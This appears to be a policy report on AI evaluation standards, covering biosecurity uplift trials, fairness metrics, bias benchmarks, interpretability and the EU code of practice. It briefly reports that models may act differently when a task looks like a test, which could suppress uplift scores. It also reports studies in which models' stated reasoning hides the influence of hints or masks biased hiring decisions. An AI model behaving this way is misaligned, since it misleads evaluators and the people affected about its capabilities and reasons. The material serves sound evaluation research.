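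A later analysis found that bad advice was also to blame. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied participants' chat transcripts and notebooks for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, in work with the research organisation RAND. In the original count, 56 of the 77 people with AI got a decision right that they could make entirely on a computer, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had acted on a choice that could have worked. Twelve people then completed the task, so the success rate at the physical stage was up to 41% (12 out of 29), almost twice the 21% implied by the original count (12 out of 56).

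Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that the older models handled poorly written questions much worse. A new trial might therefore find more uplift. They can't say how much more, because some participants who received wrong advice might have failed at the physical stage anyway. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also writing for SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience.

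Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the net effect of current chatbots on biosecurity risk fairly limited, according to Enikos's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis from September 2026. He thinks this could change as developers improve models designed for biological research. A trial of novices using chatbots wouldn't measure that danger, since trained scientists are more likely to use those models.

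Newer models may also behave differently when a task looks like a test. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives this as a possible reason for a dip in the uplift results for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from 2026. If so, a later model could score lower on uplift despite being more capable.

### How developers set thresholds

Developers can't wait for a decisive trial before they release a model. They describe dangerous levels of capability in words, collect several kinds of evidence, and judge whether a model may have reached one.

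Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, its CB-1 threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees, make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-2 covers novel weapons, and MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains it as the point at which a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Its High level covers helping novices with known threats, and its Critical level includes helping experts develop highly dangerous new ones.

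Researchers can test the threshold for known weapons by comparing how novices perform with and without a model, as Hong and colleagues did for general laboratory skills. The threshold for novel weapons needs a different test, because researchers have to judge whether a model can do the work of some of the world's best specialists, and there are too few of them to recruit for a large trial.

Anthropic treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and gave it the same chemical and biological protections as the earlier Claude Opus 5. On 1 September 2026 the company released its most capable model in two versions with different levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic concluded that the other version, Claude Mythos 5.1, had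 not reached CB-2. MCNAIR found that this decision depended heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. It knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since one that Anthropic introduced in May.

Both companies have added safeguards without proof that a model was dangerous. Último Segundo reports that Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific knowledge develop weapons. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to cyberattacks in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out that a new model had reached its Critical level. This approach suits weak evidence because a developer doesn't have to wait for a trial to find a significant effect. However, the safeguards may block legitimate research when the model would have given an attacker little help.

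The wording of the thresholds leaves developers a lot of discretion. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's High level for not specifying whether a model must enable 0.01% or 100% of novices to create a threat. If 10,000 novices tried, one would succeed at the lower figure and all of them at the higher.

Developers can also change the wording of their thresholds. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to refer to a model helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a revised version requires a model to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet, since a model could greatly help an expert team without replacing its best members. When a company writes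 the threshold, tests its own model and interprets the result, outsiders have little protection against a mistaken finding that the model is safe. Kasirzadeh therefore wants ways to hold developers responsible for such errors.

### Secrecy and open standards

Publishing detailed test material could help an attacker, and developers could train models to do well on the published questions. Evaluators therefore have good reasons to withhold some of the material, but drafters of an open standard can't agree on a test they haven't seen.

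Secrecy already makes published results hard to interpret. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers, three were unlikely ever to be made public because of security or commercial concerns. One expert said that developers' reports often leave unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a project. Without those details, a standards committee can't tell whether two companies' results are comparable.

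Anthropic (2025) asked the White House to have NIST develop national security evaluations with intelligence agencies, and to give the government the classified computing needed to run them. But experts without clearance, including most of those on international standards committees, couldn't check the tests. Other countries would have to trust the American results or build their own tests.

Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a lab could run confidential tests on several companies' models under the same conditions. Because the companies may contribute twice as much as the government, it would need rules to stop them from influencing how it tests their own products.

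A standard can still make its method public while keeping the test material secret. The 2025 laboratory trial is a partial precedent. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and they published their design after an advisory board that included biosecurity and national security experts had assessed the risks of publication. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the board but no authority over the design.

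### What a standard can require now

A standard can already specify much of the test procedure. It can require developers to state which version of a model they tested, whether its safeguards were on, what the comparison group could use, how skilled the participants were and how long they had. Paskov and colleagues collected several proposals that would make results easier to compare, including shared libraries of tasks, common rules for comparison groups and access to fixed versions of models. These details would add specifics to the request in NIST AI 800-1, the draft US guideline, that developers measure a model's potential for misuse.

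Reporting rules could require separate results, with their statistical uncertainty, for each stage of the work and each type of user. They could also require developers to report studies that found no effect and the smallest effect each study could have detected. This would make it harder to present a small trial with no significant result as evidence of safety.

A standard can also specify when safeguards must begin. It could require them once a model matches experts on an agreed question set, unless the developer has better evidence that the model would give novices little help with known weapons. Kasirzadeh supports this kind of precaution, with the burden of proof on those who want to release a model. But the best models already do well on question sets, so the rule would probably apply to nearly every new one. Its value would then depend on which safeguards it required and how well they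 were tested.

No standard can yet give a validated pass mark. To validate one, researchers would have to show that models below the mark don't meaningfully raise the chance of a real attack and that models above it do. They have no record of AI-assisted biological attacks to check a score against, and they can't ethically run a trial of a complete attack. A committee could still choose a number as a judgement about acceptable risk, for example that a model must not make novices more than 1.5 times as likely to complete an agreed task. But a trial as imprecise as the one in 2025 could not show whether a model met that limit, because its interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, extends well below and above 1.5.

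## How well can bias and interpretability be measured?

Auditors can measure bias in a hiring tool more directly than anyone can measure the risk of a biological attack, because they can examine many past decisions and don't have to run a dangerous experiment. But several reasonable measures of bias conflict, and a chatbot rarely makes a single decision that an auditor could score. Work on interpretability is further behind. Researchers have promising tools but don't agree on how to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

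### Three measures of fairness

The best-known dispute about measuring bias concerns COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the software, replied that black and white defendants with a high-risk rating were about equally likely to reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims could be true, because the two sides used different measures.

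Software of this kind flags some people as having an outcome, such as reoffending, and does not flag others. Three numbers describe how well it does this for a group:

- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the software flags anyway.
- The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom the software fails to flag.
- Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flagged people who really have the outcome.

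It seems reasonable to ask for all three to be equal across groups. Chouldechova showed that this is usually impossible, because the numbers depend on one another:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the share of the group that truly has the outcome. The equation comes from counting people in a group of *n*. The software correctly flags *np*(1 − FNR) people. For each of them, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. Dividing the number of wrongly flagged people by the *n*(1 − *p*) people without the outcome gives the false-positive rate.

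Suppose the software has a precision of 80% and a false-negative rate of 20% for each of two groups of 1,000 people. Half of group A and a fifth of group B have the outcome.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The software is four times as likely to flag an innocent person in group A as one in group B. The developer could raise group B's false-positive rate to 20% to match, but the software would then wrongly flag 160 people in that group and its precision there would fall to 50%. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if *p* is the same for both or the software never flags anyone wrongly.

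More accurate software narrows the gap but doesn't remove the conflict. With a precision of 95% and a false-negative rate of 5%, the false-positive rates would be 5% and 1.25%, still a ratio of four to one.

In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. By her equation, if precision and false-negative rates had been equal for both groups, the false-positive rate for black defendants would still have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The real gap was wider because the software missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

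### What a standard can do about the conflict

Almost no real system whose groups have different values of *p* would meet a standard that required equality on all three measures. The standard's drafters must therefore choose a measure or leave the choice to the organisation that uses the system.

The best choice depends on what happens to the people the software flags. If they receive longer sentences, a false positive is an undeserved punishment, and unequal false-positive rates mean one group suffers more of it. Chouldechova points out that some courts use risk scores to decide who should get help to avoid reoffending. In that case, a false negative could matter more, because it leaves out someone who needed the help.

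In hiring, bias can also be measured by comparing groups' selection rates, a measure Chouldechova considers better suited to employment than to criminal justice. The American four-fifths guideline uses it. Suppose the software in the example picks people for interviews and the outcome is being qualified for the job. It would interview 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Group B's rate is two-fifths of group A's, well below the guideline's four-fifths, even though the software is equally precise for both groups and misses the same share of qualified people in each.

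Selection rates are also easier to calculate than false-negative rates, because an auditor needs only a list of applicants and decisions. False-negative rates depend on how rejected applicants would have performed, which the employer never finds out. Even *p* can be misleading if past favouritism has distorted the employer's records.

Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and a committee of technical experts has no special authority to decide what is fair. The international standards bodies avoided that decision in their 2021 report on bias, which describes several fairness metrics. Having several metrics suits different uses, but a company could calculate them all and report the one that makes its product look best. A standard could prevent this by requiring the company to name and justify its metric before the test, then publish the other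 results too. Legislators could also choose a metric for each use, such as lending or hiring, and leave the standard to specify how much data an auditor needs.

### Bias in general-purpose chatbots

These measures need a decision and an outcome, but a chatbot often produces neither. It may write a story, give advice or summarise a job application, and there is usually no correct answer to compare with its text. Evaluators mostly rely instead on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule.

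BBQ is a common bias benchmark. In one of its questions, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be bad at reading.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested for this problem by running 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank the models in a similar order. The bias benchmarks often did not, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. Scores for race and gender on the same benchmark also agreed much more than scores for gender on different benchmarks, so the test's design seemed to matter more than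 the group it asked about. These patterns held for models released after October 2024 as well as for older ones.

Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between tests doesn't prove the tests are bad, because bias may have several unrelated parts. For example, a model could stereotype women in stories and still treat their job applications fairly. If bias does have unrelated parts, no single score can represent it as a whole, but developers often report only one. Desai and colleagues list eleven commercial releases from April 2025 to March 2026. Developers reported accuracy on BBQ for three of them: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For two of those three, BBQ was the only bias benchmark they reported.

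Scores also depend on how testers ask the question. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, gave eight models 200 statements containing stereotypes and asked whether they agreed, using five wordings with the same meaning. The answer changed with the wording in 17.1% of cases. Some of that was probably chance, since models can give different answers to an identical question. In a fairer comparison, answers changed in 10.5% of cases across three wordings and in 6.3% across three identical repeats. Changing the test format also reversed the ranking of nine of the 28 pairs of models, so a buyer could reach opposite conclusions about which model was less biased.

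Other studies have found similar effects:

- *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) tested 13 models, all of which stereotyped more when the prompt was set in 1990 than in 2030. Changing the intended audience moved some models' scores by 13 percentage points and barely affected others.
- *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports a large gap between asking a model to choose between two groups and asking about each group separately. Asking the model to reason first had little effect on the separate questions but increased bias in the comparisons.
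- *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that scoring the text a model writes often makes gender bias look larger than scoring the probabilities the model assigns to words.

### Do test scores predict harm?

There is little good evidence that bias tests predict how a model will treat people, though a test that did so could be useful even if it were inconsistent. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared three abstract tests of gender stereotypes about jobs with three more realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary users, and English exercises. Of seven models, the one that appeared least biased on the abstract tests was no more likely than a randomly chosen one to be the least biased on the realistic tasks. The study covered one kind of bias and few models, and it did not measure whether stereotyped writing harmed anyone.

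In a more serious example, from hiring, Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to screen CVs that differed only in signs of race or gender, such as the applicant's name. The models showed almost no bias in a simple test that included instructions not to discriminate. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12%, always in favour of black over white candidates and women over men. An auditor who looked only for discrimination against groups that have historically suffered it would have missed these differences.

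Removing names might not solve the problem either, because the models also showed bias when the only clue to race was the applicant's college.

According to *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026), tests without context may underestimate, overestimate, or misdescribe bias. Testers therefore can't simply correct for the missing context. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) adds that fill-in-the-blank tests make it hard to tell whether a model merely knows about a stereotype or acts on it.

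Some improvements would require little extra work. Gan and colleagues calculated how accurately an auditor could estimate a model's average bias from 200 answers. If all the answers came from one question template, the estimate was wrong by an average of 10.63 percentage points. Spreading the 200 answers at random over 360 templates reduced the average error to 1.86 points and the share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order from 20.6% to 4.8%. The researchers measured error against the average of their own templates, so a precise estimate could still poorly reflect a model's bias in real use.

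An employer can test a model under conditions closer to real use than its developer can, because the employer knows what instructions the model will receive and can check the resulting decisions. Standard-setters could therefore ask developers to run broad tests with many wordings, and ask employers to compare selection and error rates in their own hiring. The employers' comparison would still require a choice between fairness measures, but auditors could count the actual decisions.

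### Explanations for people affected by a decision

People use "interpretability" for two different activities. A bank may need to tell an applicant why it refused a loan, so that she can correct a mistake or appeal. A map of the model's internal calculations would not help her do either. A researcher may want to know how a model works inside, perhaps to find out whether it is hiding an ability, and would learn almost nothing about this from the bank's explanation.

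The international standard that deals most directly with explanations is TS 6254, a technical specification published in September 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). ISO normally uses technical specifications for subjects that are still developing. TS 6254 describes methods for explaining AI systems and gives guidance on which ones suit which people and which stages of a system's life. In the introduction, ISO/IEC calls the list of methods "non-exhaustive" and acknowledges that the field uses its terms inconsistently, so it adopts "explainability" as the general term.

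The definitions in a draft that ISO/IEC circulated in March 2025 show why explanations are hard to assess. The draft distinguishes between a rationale, the information that a system really used, and a justification, information that would be enough to support the decision. An explanation can give either one. Suppose a model rejects a loan applicant because of her postcode, and her income is also too low. "Your income is too low" would be a valid justification even if the model never considered her income. NIST's 2021 principles on explanation are stricter, because they require an explanation to reflect how the system reached its output.

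The draft also defines behavioural accuracy as how closely the decisions someone would expect from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. An evaluator could measure this by showing people an explanation, asking them to predict the system's next 100 decisions, and counting the correct predictions. But accurate predictions wouldn't prove that the explanation was true. If people in certain postcodes usually have low incomes, an explanation based on income could predict most decisions by a model that uses only postcodes.

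Asking people whether they find an explanation helpful would be an even weaker test, because a convincing explanation can still be wrong. An annex to the draft has sections on over-interpretation and excessive persuasion.

TS 6254 gives developers, buyers and regulators a shared vocabulary and a catalogue of methods. Its stated scope is to describe the methods and when they apply, so a bank and its regulator would probably still have to decide how accurate an explanation needs to be.

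### How honest is a model's stated reasoning?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that text reliably showed what influenced the answer, it could help rejected applicants and safety evaluators.

Researchers usually use hints to test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a particular answer, such as a claim that a professor prefers it. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 models whose weights are public. In cases where a hint changed the answer, the worst model acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time and the best 89.9%. Earlier research had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

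The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on which text the evaluator checks. In a keyword search, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers, so a user who sees only the answer would miss most acknowledgements.

These figures are not precise enough for a pass mark. Young reports that three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. If a standard required a rate of 80%, a model might fail with 75% by one method and pass with 87% by another.

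Some researchers think the test measures the wrong thing. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model may mention a hint that had no influence on its answer. If so, low rates of mentioning the hint may exaggerate how misleading the reasoning is, and high rates may give false confidence in it.

The hiring study, which doesn't depend on hints, also gave discouraging results. When the models favoured one group, their written reasoning gave neutral-sounding grounds for the decision, so a reader would not have noticed the bias. Karvonen and Marks found the bias by comparing interview rates. In a separate test, Gan and colleagues found that a model's required choice conflicted with its written explanation in 34.2% of responses. They don't treat this as proof of dishonesty, because a model that must choose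 between two options may not agree with either.

Young cites research by Baker and colleagues, who argue that a model's reasoning may help people detect dangerous behaviour even if it doesn't perfectly match the model's internal process. A standard could include a test of this, in which testers plant known faults and count how many a reviewer finds by reading the reasoning.

### Research into a model's internal workings

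Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal calculations. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to concepts, then change those patterns to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Karvonen and Marks used this approach to reduce bias in hiring. They averaged a model's activations for text about men and for text about women, and used the difference between the averages as a direction associated with gender. When the model read a new CV, they moved its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups. They did the same for race. The differences in interview rates usually fell below 1% and always stayed below 2.5%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for two models and by 1% to 3.7% for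 versions of a third.

Karvonen and Marks's result is good evidence because they judged the method by interview rates, which anyone can check without accepting a theory about what happens inside the model. However, they had to change the model's activations, which an outside auditor can't do without access to the model's internals.

Other results suggest caution about using similar tools to detect bias. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) studied probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's activations. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect, the probes scored 1.0 on artificial pairs of texts but between 0.55 and 0.75 on realistic text. An auditor who validated a probe only on artificial examples would greatly overestimate how much bias it could find.

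*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds no standard metrics for the quality of an interpretation and no consensus on the proposed ones. Researchers usually cannot check an interpretation against a correct answer, because nobody knows how the model works. Methods that succeed on small models may also fail on the largest ones.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) assesses four families of interpretability methods against three scientific requirements: that evidence could prove a claim wrong, that other researchers can reproduce it, and that it predicts what the model will do. None of the four meets all three. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many candidate concepts, fail on reproducibility. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), an automated reviewer found an average of 2.83 reproducibility problems per interpretability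 project, more than any other type of problem.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a common framework for evaluating interpretability claims on five dimensions. They also say it isn't clear whether current methods are good enough to deal with failures that behavioural tests miss, though dealing with those failures is the main reason to include interpretability in a safety standard. The framework could become a basis for agreement, but so far it is one group's proposal, and there is no accepted pass mark for interpretations of a model's internal workings.

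### How ready is each subject for a standard?

| Subject | What evaluators can measure | What people still dispute | What a standard could require now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in one type of decision | Selection and error rates for each group | Which rates should be equal | A measure chosen in advance, with the other rates published |
| Bias in chatbots | How answers differ across many prompts | Whether the scores predict harm | Varied wording and tests in realistic settings |
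| Explanations for affected people | How well an explanation predicts decisions | How accurate it must be, and whether it must give the real reasons | A statement of whether it is a rationale or a justification |
| A model's internal workings | Whether a tool finds or fixes a known fault | How to check an interpretation when nobody knows the answer | Access for qualified researchers and a record of what they could not establish |

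Bias in a single type of decision is the most ready for a standard. The measures work, and the remaining dispute is about values, which legislators could settle without waiting for more research. Almost everyone would like to understand AI models better, but interpretability still lacks a valid measure, and developing one requires more research.

A standard can cover a subject that can't be measured. NIST's framework asks organisations to document the risks they cannot measure and to consider other ways of tracking them. Barrett and colleagues include tracking such risks among the minimum expectations in their profile for general-purpose models. A developer that couldn't explain an important behaviour would have to record that, so later evaluators would know what to examine.

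### Would an early standard fix a poor measure in place?

Once a standard names a particular test, developers have a reason to train their models to pass it. For example, if a standard set a pass mark for accuracy on BBQ, developers could reach it by making their models better at reasoning, without reducing bias. In *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that the design of some bias benchmarks leads models to give evasive answers that ignore the question. They also found that Llama2-7B-Chat, an older model from Meta, did well at identifying bias on BBQ but wrongly labelled more than 90% of unbiased content as biased.

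A committee might take years to replace a weak test of bias or interpretability in a standard. Such a test would do more damage in a harmonised standard, because the EU AI Act presumes that systems meeting a harmonised standard comply with the legal requirements it covers. A company could keep relying on the test after researchers had shown that it measured the wrong thing, at least until someone revised the standard or proved that the system broke the law.

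But waiting doesn't keep poor measures out of use. Developers adopted BBQ without a standards body requiring it, and they can keep choosing whichever benchmark they like. A standard for chatbots could improve on this by fixing the rules for testing instead of the questions. It could require several benchmarks, many wordings and at least one realistic task, and keep the list of approved benchmarks in a separate document that a smaller group could update. Desai and colleagues have published their data so that researchers can check whether a new benchmark agrees with existing ones, and a committee could require that check before adding a benchmark to the list.

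The formulas for error rates in hiring or lending won't go out of date, but a committee could still write the wrong one into a standard. A measure that suits sentencing may not suit hiring, so requiring the same measure for every use would apply one committee's judgement to uses it had never considered. Separate rules for each use would take longer to write but would be easier to correct.

An early pass mark would be riskiest for interpretability. If a standard required models to mention hints in 90% of cases, developers could train them to mention every hint, including those that had no effect. The score would rise even if the models' explanations became no more accurate, and evaluators would lose one of the few signs they have of a misleading explanation. Rules on access and record-keeping carry less of this risk because they don't depend on any one method. They may also be worth adopting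 early, since auditors without access to a model's internals can't use better methods when researchers find them.

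## How did the European code of practice separate mandatory from optional risks?

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets priorities among risks that nobody could measure well when it was written. Its first two drafts required signatories with highly capable models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The final text of July 2025 requires them to consider risks to fundamental rights but lets them decide that discrimination needs no full assessment. They must always fully assess the risks from weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

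### What the AI Act counts as a systemic risk

What providers of the most capable models must look for under Article 55 of the AI Act depends on the definition of systemic risk. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reproduces the definition, which comes from Article 3(65). A systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
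- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole".
- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies that build products on a model.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Fundamental rights are the rights in the EU's Charter, which include privacy, free expression and freedom from discrimination. A risk to these rights can therefore be systemic, but it must still meet the other conditions.

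Recital 110 of the Act gives examples of systemic risks, including chemical and biological weapons, harmful bias and discrimination, and damage to privacy. Recitals explain what legislators meant and don't impose duties by themselves. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* sorted the Act's risks into four categories for a survey, one of which was bias and discrimination. Neither the definition nor the recital ranks the risks.

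A model's reach also helps determine whether the Act treats it as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. But the Commission can designate a less capable model as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as how many businesses and people use it.

### From six mandatory risks to four

The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and about 1,000 people and organisations took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Some of the experts had already raised concerns about extreme risks. Markus Anderljung, for example, asked NIST in 2022 to restore its passage on catastrophic events. These concerns alone don't explain the final mandatory list, since the drafters twice included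 discrimination before removing it.

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* came out in November 2024 and the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in December. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) quotes the lists from the March 2025 draft. *GPAI Code of Practice*, by ALLAI, an organisation that advised the drafters, explains the final version. The table shows what happened to each subject, with the drafters' headings in quotation marks.

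| Subject | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Mandatory: "Chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks" | Mandatory, under almost the same heading | Mandatory: "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN)" | Mandatory |
| Cyberattacks | Mandatory: "Cyber offence" | Mandatory: "Cyber offence" | Mandatory: "cyber offence" | Mandatory |
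| Loss of control | Mandatory: "Loss of Control" | Mandatory: "Loss of human oversight" | Mandatory: "loss of control" | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory: "Automated use of models for AI Research and Development" | An example under loss of oversight | Not a separate mandatory risk | Not a separate mandatory risk |
| Manipulation | Mandatory: "Persuasion and manipulation" | Mandatory: "Large-scale, harmful manipulation" | Mandatory: "harmful manipulation" | Mandatory |
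| Discrimination | Mandatory: "Large-scale discrimination" | Mandatory: "Large-scale, illegal discrimination" | Optional: "risk to non-discrimination" | Depends on the provider's analysis |
| Privacy | Optional: "large-scale privacy infringements and surveillance" | For consideration: "privacy infringements and surveillance" | Optional: "risk to privacy and the protection of personal data" | Depends on the provider's analysis |

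Both 2024 drafts include "Lack of explainability or transparency" among the circumstances that can contribute to a systemic risk, but the code never listed it as a risk itself.

In November the drafters still had open questions, including which risks to add and how to treat AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital-rights group, asked them to broaden the entry on discrimination and drop "large-scale", citing evidence of serious bias in existing models. It also wanted the drafters to show how they weighed each risk's probability against its severity, because they seemed to give theoretical dangers extra weight for their catastrophic scope.

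In December, the drafters listed the considerations behind their choices. Some concern the nature of the harm, such as whether it happens quickly, sets off further harm, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people affect many. The practical ones are whether the risk is recognised in major international documents and whether a model's provider can assess it. A biological attack fits nearly all the considerations about the nature of the harm. Discrimination usually builds up more slowly, but it is recognised in major international documents, and researchers had already tested models for it. The drafters didn't publish a calculation or say in the draft how many considerations a risk must satisfy, so discrimination's place depended on how they weighed them.

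Discrimination stayed on the mandatory list, with a narrower description. The entry now covered illegal discrimination that results from a model's own tendencies, for instance when many organisations use the model for important automated decisions, and excluded intentional misuse. For every risk they identified, signatories also had to define a level that would be unacceptable, at least without safeguards, so a provider would have had to set such a level for discrimination.

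Discrimination became an optional risk in the March draft, as Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues say. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) dates the change to December, but the December draft lists "Large-scale, illegal discrimination" under "Selected Systemic Risks", which signatories committed to treating as systemic. The confusion probably arose because the December draft also introduced a separate list of "additional risks for consideration", which included privacy and other fundamental rights.

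In March the drafters renamed that list "Other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks" and moved discrimination to it. They also made risk levels compulsory only for the four selected risks, so a provider that chose to assess discrimination no longer had to define an unacceptable level of it. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the numerical performance targets that the December draft had proposed for signatories.

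### The dispute over fundamental rights

The drafters based the change partly on the definition of systemic risk. According to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), they required a causal link between a risk and a model's high-impact capabilities. The risk of cyberattacks clearly meets that test when an advanced model can plan an attack that weaker models cannot. Stereotyping fits less easily because small and old models also produce stereotypes.

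They also argued that rights harms were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". The Act has separate rules for AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. An employer or the maker of a hiring tool knows how people will use the tool, while the provider of the underlying model may not.

The chairs' third reason was to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used, according to their quote in *Civil society's urgent warning*, a letter from campaign groups and researchers.

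In March 2025, the Act's lead negotiators objected in a public letter to the Commission that they had never intended assessments of risks to rights and democracy to be voluntary. They accused the drafters of confusing the question of which models fall under the strictest rules with the question of which risks the providers of those models must assess. The letter is good evidence of what the negotiators wanted, but they wrote it after the Act had become law, and it has no legal force.

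CDT made a more detailed case against relying on other laws. It found a gap in each one:

| Law or rule | Why it may miss discrimination by a general-purpose model |
|---|---|
| AI Act rules for high-risk systems | They don't apply to every product built on a model, and the maker of a product may be unable to change the model itself |
| AI Act assessments of effects on fundamental rights | They apply only to public authorities and some private organisations |
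| General Data Protection Regulation | Regulators decide case by case whether it applies to a trained model |
| Digital Services Act | Its risk assessments cover only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Digital Markets Act | It covers designated "gatekeeper" companies and requires no assessment of risks to rights |

These gaps weaken the claim that other laws are enough, but the drafters were right that users should run some of the tests. Users may not be best placed to fix the faults they find, though. The researchers who reduced hiring bias by adjusting a model's internal calculations needed access that most employers don't have. CDT also complained that the March draft didn't require providers to tell product makers what they had done to detect bias. A company could then be responsible for a fault it knew little about and couldn't fix.

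The argument from existing company frameworks is the weakest, because a framework written before the code may leave out something that the law requires. The campaign groups reviewed the frameworks that the chairs had cited and found that only one aimed to address human rights and child abuse material meaningfully. Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. Basing the code on those frameworks made it more likely to have the same omissions.

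Several critics blamed pressure from companies. Torchio and Goodger cite a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that industry had privileged access to meetings and special workshops. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that a participant at a drafting workshop defended lighter requirements as a way to stop Europe missing out on AI innovation. These accounts are reasonable evidence that competitiveness influenced the draft. They don't show that companies asked for the change on discrimination, and the drafters also had a legal argument for it, which they might have accepted without pressure from companies.

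### Which reading does the law support?

Neither side's reading fits the whole Act well. The negotiators argued that the risks of the largest models are significant by nature and need no further narrowing. That reading gives little purpose to the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which legislators put in the Act's definition of systemic risk. A serious harm that every cheap chatbot causes to the same degree as the largest models may not be a systemic risk under the Act, even if other laws prohibit it.

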